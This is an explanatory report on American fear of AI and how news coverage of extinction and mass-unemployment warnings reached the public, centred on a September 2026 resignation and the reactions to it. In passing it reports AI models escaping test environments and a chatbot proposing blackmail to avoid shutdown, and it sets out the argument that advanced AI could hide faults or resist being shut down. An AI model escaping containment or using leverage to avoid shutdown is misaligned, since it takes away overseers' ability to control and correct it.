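# American Anxiety About AI and News Coverage of Extinction and Job-Loss Warnings

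## The two warnings and how news can shape opinion

Most American adults say artificial intelligence (AI) worries them. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reported that in June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. By October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, Bull (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The gravest warnings come from insiders, the current and former employees and executives of the companies that build advanced AI. Since 2023, some have said publicly that it could kill everyone or put much of the workforce out of work.

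People disagree about how much the warnings, and the news coverage of them, caused the worry. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, evidently thinks they contributed a good deal. He called AI leaders "irresponsible" for scaring the public, according to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took a Politico poll as a sign that most Americans accepted AI leaders' claims about the destruction of humanity. But a poll can show that people hold a belief without showing where they got it.

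### What the warnings claim

An extinction warning is a public statement that AI could kill all or nearly all humans. The argument is that people could lose control of AI. Frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models, are working toward superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Engineers train these systems on data instead of writing out their behavior line by line, so a system may end up with aims its makers did not intend. They can notice and correct this fault while the system is weak, but a system that could out-plan them might hide the fault or resist being shut down. If its aims disregarded human welfare, it could kill people deliberately or as a side effect.

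Skeptics can dispute several steps in this argument. Superintelligence may be far off, or engineers may learn to control it in time. But Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the frontier lab Anthropic, said the company has no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems and put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Huang puts the chance of an AI doomsday at zero. Researchers call such a personal estimate a p(doom), the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. These estimates are hard to compare because they can cover different outcomes. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, gives odds of 10% to 20%, but for "catastrophe", a wider category than Hubinger's extinction.

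A job-loss warning is a public forecast that AI will cause mass unemployment or remove a large share of some kind of work. This could happen without anyone losing control of AI. If a machine can do the same work for less than a worker's wage, an employer has a reason to replace the worker, and that reason is stronger the more reliably the machine follows instructions. Whether mass unemployment follows depends largely on whether cheaper production creates new kinds of work for people or AI does the new work too. Huang also objects to these forecasts. In July 2026 he complained that some AI leaders were frightening Americans with talk of mass unemployment, according to The News International's *Huang says AI warnings are 'scaring' the public* (2026).

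People can test the job-loss warning against experience much more easily than the extinction warning. Layoffs happen one employer at a time and show up in payroll statistics. No one would survive extinction to learn from it, so people can judge that warning only by arguments, lesser incidents and the credibility of the person giving it.

### Four routes from news to opinion

Agenda-setting is the effect of news coverage on which issues people think important. The founding study, McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), argued that readers judge how much an issue matters by the length and position of stories about it. It compared the priorities of the media with those of uncommitted voters in one community and found that they matched. A match at a single moment cannot show whether coverage shaped voters' priorities or editors followed their readers. Iyengar, Peters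 and Kinder's *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (1982) still called the evidence mixed and noted that scholars disagreed about the direction of cause. McCombs's later paper, *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, put most such comparisons at a correlation of 0.5 or better, where 1 would be a perfect match. A month of front-page resignations could raise AI's salience, meaning its place on people's list of national problems, without making anyone think it more dangerous. The distraction hypothesis, which holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, also assumes that attention is limited.

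Framing is the effect that stressing one aspect of an issue has on how people judge it. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more prominent in a text, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. His best-known illustration comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the first program was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble, but 22% did when the same program was described as one in which 400 people would die. In AI coverage, a story about a lab racing recklessly toward superintelligence suggests a pause as the remedy, while a story about the same lab automating office work suggests help for the unemployed.

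News frames about AI are not always frightening. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, examined coverage from March to October 2020 and found a "social progress" frame in 55% of it and a "Pandora's box" frame, of technology out of control, in 33%. They therefore expected people who followed technology news to grow more favorable to AI. Entman cautions that a frame researchers detect in a text may not influence readers, because they bring their own ideas to it.

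An elite cue is a signal from a trusted politician or other leader that people use to form an opinion. The standard account, Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), argues that people rarely have fixed attitudes on specific issues and, when asked, put together an answer mostly from whatever ideas come to mind first. Political leaders supply many of those ideas through the media, and Republicans and Democrats can adopt their party's position without studying the issue. When the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the extinction risk "scary as hell" and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders worked on a bill to pause AI development, voters on both sides received a cue to take the risk seriously. Party positions may still be unsettled, though. In ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*, Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania,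 observed that concern is bipartisan and that the public "is waiting to see what politicians will do".

The last route is the availability cascade, a chain reaction in which a claim seems more plausible because people repeat it more often, whether or not it is true. The term comes from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) starts with the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut by which people judge an event likely if examples come easily to mind, and adds two social processes. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a danger adopt the belief of those around them. For example, one neighbor says a waste dump is unsafe, a second believes it because the first does, and a third, who would have dismissed the claim from one neighbor, takes it seriously because two believe it. In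 a reputational cascade, people say what they think others want to hear, whatever their private doubts. Each person who repeats the claim makes it easier to recall and harder to question. Kuran and Sunstein call activists, officials or journalists who set out to start the process "availability entrepreneurs".

Kuran and Sunstein's main case is Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State beside a dump holding more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. From 1978, local press stories and a residents' campaign led by Lois Gibbs turned the site into a national emergency. Experts who urged caution risked accusations of a cover-up. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion to clean up waste sites. According to Kuran and Sunstein, later peer-reviewed studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

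Kuran and Sunstein did not use "cascade" to mean a false alarm. They wrote that campaigns to start cascades often bring social benefits by forcing neglected problems into the open, and they counted the struggle for black civil rights among their examples. They also warned that media neglect can leave people ignorant of a genuine danger. Lichtenberg applies this to AI, writing that a cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one. The September 2026 episode, as this report calls the burst of extinction coverage after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on September 8, began with a resignation post that drew more than 100 million views. That view count is not evidence for or against what the post said. A colleague who confirms a claim from his own work adds some evidence, but a stranger who shares it because everyone else has adds almost none.

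### How to read a poll

A pollster estimates what a whole population thinks from the answers of a few thousand people, and how those people came to take part matters more than how many there are. For a probability panel, such as Pew's American Trends Panel, the pollster recruits members by random sampling, usually of home addresses, and surveys them repeatedly. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers who signed up, often for small rewards. YouGov, which has repeatedly asked workers about the automation of their own jobs (charted by Our World in Data, 2026), uses an opt-in panel. Pollsters weight both kinds of sample, counting some answers more heavily so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age and education. Weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody measured. For instance, people who fill in online surveys for rewards may be more at ease with AI than others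 of the same age and schooling.

The margin of error measures how far a poll result could be off because of chance in who was sampled. For the June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports a margin of 1.8 percentage points at 95% confidence. If Pew drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 would give a result within 1.8 points of the true figure. The textbook formula for a simple random sample, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 1.7 points when p, the share giving an answer, is one half and n is 3,488; weighting typically widens the margin a little. Chance affects both polls in a comparison, so if each has a margin of 1.8 points, the margin on the difference is 1.8 × √2, or about 2.5 points. A rise of two points from one year to the next could therefore be noise. The formula doesn't account for changes in question wording, and Pew worded its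 2021 question on concern differently from the later ones.

Whether a poll asks about concern, likelihood, fear or priorities matters at least as much. Pew's question on concern has respondents weigh it against excitement, and 37% said they felt both equally. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, but that is a forecast, and a retired person can make it without worrying. Someone may also think extinction very improbable and still dread it. Chapman University's annual survey measures fears. In 2026 it found Americans more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). To learn about priorities, a pollster has to have people rank issues or name the most important one unprompted, because many who say they are very concerned when an interviewer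 brings up AI would not have mentioned it themselves.

The answer options can also change a poll's results. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* shows that when people could call AI's present effect on society mixed, a majority did, while 35% called it negative and 10% positive. Without that option, the people in the middle would have had to pick a side or decline to answer. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, that about a fifth of respondents choose "not sure" on some AI questions. If Zaller is right that people compose their answers on the spot, a frightening news story will also influence polls taken that week, and the effect may fade by the next month.

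### Rival explanations for the rise in worry

News coverage is one of at least six possible explanations for American anxiety about AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) reviews earlier research and concludes that coverage has the most influence when people have little personal experience of a technology.

That condition holds far better for extinction, which nobody has experienced, than for chatbots. The argument in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* therefore implies that if coverage is causing the worry, it should change beliefs about extinction more than opinions of everyday tools. The argument also implies that worry should rise after bursts of news, most of all among the people who saw them.

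Personal use is the second possible explanation. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) cites Pew figures showing that 49% of adults used chatbots by February 2026, up from 33% two years before. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that people in wealthy nations with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, although familiarity might be expected to calm them. Gallup named this pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West". Because the finding compares countries, it cannot show whether the users themselves are the ones who worry.

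Layoffs could cause worry even without forecasts. If so, worry should be strongest among people who have lost work to AI or seen colleagues lose it. Local data centers, which house the computers that run AI, give people another grievance. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77% worried about higher electricity rates, and says a majority came to oppose the centers in February and March 2026. That shift came too late to explain the rise in concern that Pew had already recorded by 2023, though it may have made people more willing to believe the worst in September 2026.

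Distrust of technology companies is older and more general. In a Bentley University and Gallup survey reported in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, only 27% of adults trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Distrust may also affect which messages people believe. Kuran and Sunstein observed that when a chemical industry spokesman says a dump is safe, listeners discount the statement because he has a stake in it, and may even become more suspicious. People could react the same way to reassurance from an AI company or a chipmaker, while their distrust could make a warning from an employee who has just quit more convincing.

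Finally, people may be worried because AI systems have done worrying things. In July 2026, two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a closed test environment, and more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs then signed a letter asking the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. This explanation is the hardest to separate from the effect of news coverage, because nearly everyone who knows of the escape learned of it from the news. Their alarm could come from the event itself or from the way journalists covered it.

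Most research on attitudes to AI cannot separate these causes. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys, which can show worry and coverage rising together but seldom show which caused the other. Survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign what people read, made up 12.4%, and analyses of news media made up 3.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that little research has examined whether people change their minds about extinction when they hear the arguments.

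## How extinction warnings reached a mass audience

Insiders and other AI researchers warned of extinction for more than three years before one of them reached a mass audience. An open letter made national news in March 2023. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, asked AI labs to stop training systems more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 experts signed, but anyone could sign online and many signers were not experts. No major lab agreed to pause.

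Geoffrey Hinton left Google that May. Lichtenberg recounts that Hinton told *The New York Times* he had once thought general AI was decades away but no longer did. According to the commentator Andrew Doyle, Hinton later gave a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within thirty years. Lichtenberg describes these much-quoted odds as the chance of "catastrophe".

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. *The New York Times* covered it the same day in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). By that summer, anyone who followed the news closely could have known that the heads of the leading labs took the risk of extinction seriously.

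Interest seems to have fallen after 2024. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, described 2023 and 2024 as the peak of worry about AI risk. He complained that some of the least sensible people had become the most prominent in those years, often through sensational social media accounts, and that a backlash was bound to follow. By March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy was asking why people had stopped discussing the end of the world. It observed that they had since started using AI for work, for school and to plan their children's birthday parties.

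### Resignations before September 2026

Two safety researchers drew attention by resigning publicly, the first while worry was still near its peak and the second after it had faded. The first, Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024. He had been head of alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. In a post that people viewed 6.1 million times, he complained that the company now put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, resigned the same month. Lichtenberg thinks much of the public attributed these departures to company politics because they followed the brief ouster of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the previous November.

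Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". The letter received about 1 million views in 48 hours. In a passage that Gizmodo quoted, Sharma wrote that the peril came "not just" from AI or biological weapons but from "a whole series of interconnected crises", described in a footnote as a "poly-crisis". Sharma did not explain in those lines what AI would do to readers.

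The July 2026 letter on "deliberately pacing" AI development carried more institutional weight because its signers included at least 1,100 people from the frontier labs, among them OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic who signed it, later said that many employees of AI developers "desperately want to slow down" so they can learn to build AI more safely. But Lichtenberg judged that no earlier warning provoked a political response as fast or as bipartisan as the one in September.

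### The September 2026 episode, day by day

On September 3, OpenAI launched a model called Astra. "Welcome to the AGI era," its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. *Ten days that changed the course of AI*, a Reuters reconstruction (Bensinger and Seetharaman, 2026), reports that moments earlier the company had admitted it was increasingly unable to control or even monitor its systems. The article quotes milder words from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who said that understanding exactly what models can do "gets harder" as they become more capable.

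Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X late on Tuesday, September 8, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Coxon was 27 and little known outside the field. According to Gizmodo, he had joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on its GPT-4o model and moved to Anthropic only in 2026. He specialized in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, so he had spent three years making models more capable and was not a safety specialist.

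Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His argument was narrower than many summaries suggested. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out. He urged other employees to reconsider their jobs and said he was leaving the industry.

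Coxon had prepared the announcement and, Gizmodo noted, gave *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted it. In an interview the next day, published in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had quit two months before his company equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. By then the post had more than 115 million views, and by September 10 it had more than 150 million, according to Fortune (2026).

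Within a day Evan Hubinger, still the head of Alignment Science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. That period runs to 2036, six years beyond the one Coxon gave. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the author and computer scientist Cal Newport found the replies to Coxon more shocking than the resignation, because former lab employees had made such claims before.

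Other colleagues joined in. Marks wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years, and that more senior employees were generally more concerned. He said developers continued partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believed they were racing against less responsible developers. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" and soon quit as well. On September 9, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the company's board. He expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

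The story reached television on September 9, when Bret Baier interviewed Coxon on Fox News. Coxon told him that self-improving AI could be capable of taking over the world by the end of the decade unless development slowed, and that countries had no choice but to cooperate. NBC News, *TIME* and *Variety* also ran the story, according to The Daily Wire. The warning therefore reached conservative and general audiences within days of each other.

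On Saturday, September 12, the story shifted from a dispute between a former employee and two companies to a demand from the companies' own leaders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement of AI models because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and a recent hacking incident had shown what a swarm of disobedient AI agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The disaster he dated was thus mainly economic, although many readers came across the essay during a week of talk about extinction.

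Amodei proposed three steps. First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and he asked governments to require other labs to do the same. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that this did not mean halting technical progress. He still thought the 2023 pause idea had made little sense at the time, because models were so weak that studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

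Altman agreed with Amodei the same day and promised outside evaluators similar access. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI trains rival models and sells Anthropic data center capacity, wrote, "Dario is right." Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, also backed a slower pace. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya objected that Amodei was arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that the essay was not necessarily a direct response to Coxon but would have much the same effect.

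President Trump replied on Monday, September 14, in a series of social media posts. He called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX", and efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026) reported that he also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Until then, prominent politicians in both parties had treated the warning as serious. Republican voters now had conflicting cues from Senator Ted Cruz and the president.

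### How large the audience was

The view counts are the most precise figures about the episode, but they do not measure how many people heard the warning. X counts a view when a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, and one user can generate several. Lichtenberg at one point describes the total as "over 100 million accounts", which the count cannot support. X is also international, so many viewers were not Americans. The figures for Leike and Sharma come from the same article. *Fortune* journalists used generative AI as a research tool for it, and an editor checked the facts.

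Even with those cautions, the gap is very large. Sharma's letter drew about 1 million views in 48 hours, while Coxon's post drew more than 115 million in roughly one day. Coxon's count on September 10 was about 25 times Leike's total of 6.1 million. Repeat views and foreign readers inflate all three counts, but they could explain these ratios only if they inflated Coxon's far more than the others.

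The evidence on news coverage is less exact. Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, called fears about AI the "consensus top story" of the three evening newscasts at the time of Trump's posts. Graham (2026), in *BROADCAST BIAS*, a column for Fox News, complained of doomsday warnings from the anchors David Muir, Tom Llamas and Savannah Guthrie. Bonilla wrote for NewsBusters, a site run by the Media Research Center. Graham has long worked for the center, a conservative watchdog, so the two accounts are not independent. Still, their complaint was about tone, and the lead story of a broadcast can be checked against the record.

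The accounts of a peak in 2023 and 2024, a lull by early 2026 and a surge in September come from writers describing what they noticed, not from systematic counts. A researcher could test them by running the same search through a news database or television transcripts for every month since 2023, then calculating the share of AI stories that are about extinction. A count alone could mislead because AI coverage as a whole may grow, so extinction stories could become more numerous while making up a smaller share of it.

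Google Trends shows a search term's popularity relative to its own peak, not the number of searches. Search interest in "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on June 5, 2025, stayed high for eight weeks and dropped back on August 2, but people who looked for a cause in the news found no convincing one. A rise in September 2026 would fit the dates of Coxon's post and the interviews far better, though it would show curiosity and not necessarily fear.

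### Why Coxon's warning spread

People more senior than Coxon had given similar warnings. Hinton has a Nobel Prize, Leike ran the alignment work at OpenAI, and leaders of two labs signed the July letter. Coxon's warning may have spread further partly because it differed from the others more than it seems. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but the line he quotes from it is a complaint about priorities at one company. Sharma warned of several crises. Coxon put everyone's death, a date and two culprits into a few short sentences that people outside the field could understand at once and repeat accurately.

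Wording cannot be the whole explanation, because the May 2023 statement also named extinction in a single sentence and had far more eminent backers. Its signers, though, kept running the companies while asking the world to take the risk seriously. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explained that warnings from the labs had often failed because critics hear hypocrisy or marketing when executives warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development. Those charges were harder to make against Coxon, who was accusing his employers and had given up money by leaving before his shares vested.

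Of the explanations commentators offered, Hubinger's confirmation has the best support. Axios wrote that the warning became "vastly more explosive" once he backed it. In *An Anthropic exit becomes an extinction debate*, a newsletter written two days after the resignation, Mink (2026) identified Hubinger's figure, rather than Coxon's accusation, as the line spreading across the internet. A company can dismiss a departing employee as disgruntled or ill-informed, but that is much harder when the person in charge of the relevant research publicly agrees with him and keeps his job.

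Serving insiders had given high estimates before. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and Musk had put the risk as high as 20%, but neither figure set off a comparable alarm. Hubinger's estimate may have done so because millions of people were asking that day whether Coxon was telling the truth, and Hubinger confirmed that he was. If so, the confirmation multiplied an audience that Coxon had already found, and something else explains how he found it. Hourly view counts from before and after Hubinger's reply would help settle this.

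Another explanation is that events had made the warning believable. Over the summer, PBS noted in its report on Coxon, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and into real computer systems. Bensinger and Seetharaman found that worries about AI "going rogue" had grown since then. The timing fits this explanation, and both Marks and Amodei cited the incidents as reasons for concern. The July letter weakens the case somewhat, since it followed the first disclosures but had much less effect. Several disclosures may have had to accumulate, or a letter about policy may have given people less to react to than one man's resignation did.

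Lichtenberg puts most weight on the opposition to data centers. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and other pollsters found 71% or more against having one nearby. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had welcomed the industry but then moved to restrict it. According to Axios' *Let data reign* (2026), Trump warned Americans on August 31, a week before Coxon's post, that if they killed "the Golden Goose" they would have only themselves to blame, and the message confused some of his supporters.

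Existing resentment of AI companies may have been necessary for the September reaction, but it was plainly not sufficient. It gave people a motive to share an accusation against the companies, and politicians had less to lose by joining in. There was no such resentment when Hinton left Google in 2023. But opposition to data centers became a majority view in February and March 2026, so it was already forming when Sharma resigned and was well established when the July letter appeared. No one has shown that the people who spread Coxon's post were the ones who objected to data centers, who complained mostly about electricity bills and land.

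People writing about a sensation are more likely to underrate chance than any other explanation. A post that becomes visible enough early on attracts more readers because it already has many, and that early visibility can depend on something as trivial as the hour it appeared or which large account shared it first. Lichtenberg notes that similar posts can therefore end up with very different audiences. If chance is the explanation, one of the several warnings since 2023 was fairly likely to reach a mass audience, and there may be no deep reason why it was Coxon's. This explanation fits the facts, but it would also fit almost any other pattern of successes and failures. The order in which large accounts shared the post would be better evidence, and X holds those data.

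The explanations can all be partly true. Chance or the newspaper exclusive could have given Coxon his first few million views, hostility to the industry could have made people eager to share the post, and Hubinger's reply could have kept it in the news for a second day. Amodei's essay and Trump's posts then gave editors new reasons to cover the story, whether or not people were still sharing the original post. Because there is only one such success to study, nobody can say how far the warning would have spread without any one of these factors.

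### Did someone organize the wave?

Some conservatives concluded that the reaction was too fast to be spontaneous. In *The Birth of a Panic*, a column for PJ Media, Thorne (2026) asked how an unknown researcher's warning could be "immediately everywhere", with legislators ready to regulate. Thorne wrote that none of it was an accident and quoted the physicist Andrew Côté, who believes that nearly every recent moral panic is "a politically funded operation". Speed is weak evidence for this, because cascades can be fast without an organizer. Reporters and senators who had followed the summer's incidents could notice a post with 100 million views without being prompted.

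There is solid evidence that donors and campaigners had been paying to spread the extinction message. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects through a digital media program and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week course in Berkeley, supported about a dozen experienced content creators on condition that 60% of their output in those weeks concerned AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe.

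ControlAI, a British nonprofit, reached a mass audience by paying YouTube creators. The videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total. A single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of *SciShow*, a popular science program hosted by Hank Green, drew 1.8 million. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, defended the approach by citing a "massive awareness gap" and the number of people who get their information from such creators. Green said he wanted viewers to hear a range of opinions, and that he leaned toward thinking the idea that AI would kill everyone was "silly."

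Campaigners also learned what makes such a video spread. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, had little success with one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs a research nonprofit, told the fellows in Berkeley that technical language lost people, whereas "I think we might all die" made strangers in bars want to hear more. Coxon's post was similarly direct, though that doesn't show that anyone coached him.

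David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI and now the founder of a political fund for the industry, had already blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Campaigners reply that the discontent is too broad for that to be the cause. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute noted that Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders had endorsed the same declaration on AI policy. This fairly answers the claim that one political side invented the discontent, but not all of the endorsers fear extinction. According to the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI. By the campaigners' own research, years of effort had not made extinction a leading public worry by the spring of 2026.

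The sums and audiences also look small beside the September wave. The media program would cost $1.2 million a year at $100,000 a month, and the sponsored videos with published view counts got one or two million views each. The April report does not connect this money to Coxon. The *Wall Street Journal* exclusive shows that he planned his exit for maximum attention, as people with announcements commonly do, but not that a donor paid for it.

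Donors may have had more influence through older, less visible spending. For a decade, wealthy technology donors put hundreds of millions of dollars into nonprofits and grants meant to persuade elite institutions that AI could be an existential threat. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the money funded training for people who went on to work in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Two of the most influential donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic. This spending plausibly helped create a profession whose members were in a position to say that Coxon was right. But helping to create a profession is different from organizing the events of one week, and its members could still be correct about the danger.

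Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump backed political funds on the other side, which accused "doomers" of impeding American progress and promoting regulation that would favor Anthropic. Merve Hickok, the president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, said that spending by the opposing camps had polarized the field and drawn attention away from AI's effects on civil rights.

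Critics of the industry blame the companies themselves for spreading the warnings. The technology journalist Karl Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, thinks they talked the press into "hyperbolic doomsday gibberish", and the British science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story the industry has imposed. The companies did have an interest in appearing to own a very powerful technology. Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and some people read Hubinger's post as calculated "fear marketing", while others read it as a public relations disaster.

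The marketing theory does not fit Coxon well, since he accused both companies of irresponsibility and by his account no longer held a stake in either's success. Hubinger and Amodei still worked for Anthropic and so had a stake in its success, but Anthropic's leaders had acknowledged the same danger in 2023, before the company had a listing to promote. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety practices, denied that advocates raise the alarm to help AI labs. But he said many in the movement risked being "too cozy" with the companies to propose measures that would really hurt them.

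## How forecasts of mass unemployment became news

Job-loss warnings made headlines long before AI companies began to issue them. *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of American employment was in occupations at high risk of automation. Frey and Osborne worked with machine learning researchers to judge whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgments and used it to rate 702 occupations. The ratings described what might become technically possible, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not estimating how many jobs employers would automate, which also depends on wages, regulation and whether customers will accept a machine. Headlines often left out this distinction. Big Think, for example, reported the estimate as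 47% of jobs disappearing within 25 years.

### Amodei's forecast of May 2025

The best-known job-loss warning from an insider came on May 28, 2025, when Axios published an interview with Dario Amodei under the headline "A white-collar bloodbath". He said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, in fields such as technology, finance, law and consulting, and raise unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. He also described a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs".

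Amodei based the forecast on how quickly AI models were improving and how companies would respond. Anthropic's research showed that people were mainly using AI to help them do their jobs, but he expected companies to move toward having AI do the jobs itself, in "as little as a couple of years or less". Axios reported that he and others feared employers would then notice the savings at about the same time, stop opening new positions, stop filling vacant ones and then replace existing staff.

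This explains how mass unemployment could happen, but not where the figures came from. The labor force was then about 170 million and unemployment was 4.2%, so a rate of 10% would have meant about 10 million more people out of work, and 20% about 27 million more. Axios did not report how many entry-level white-collar jobs there were or how many displaced workers would find other work, so readers could not check whether losing half of those jobs would raise unemployment as much as Amodei predicted.

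The Axios article's "other side" was a passage by Sam Altman about how prosperous the present would look to a lamplighter. Altman had written it the previous September, so it was not a reply to Amodei. The article listed layoffs at Microsoft, Walmart and CrowdStrike as signs that companies were already pulling back, but only CrowdStrike's entry quoted the company naming AI as a reason.

Other outlets changed the forecast as they repeated it. Morris (2025), writing for *Fortune* the same day, kept the word "could" but opened with Amodei warning that "your fears about AI taking people's jobs are absolutely correct". The Post Millennial wrote in *Anthropic CEO says AI could wipe out HALF of entry-level white-collar jobs* that unemployment "will likely spike by 10-20 percent". This presented the increase as likely rather than possible, and changing "to" into "by" raised the worst case from 20%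 to about 24%.

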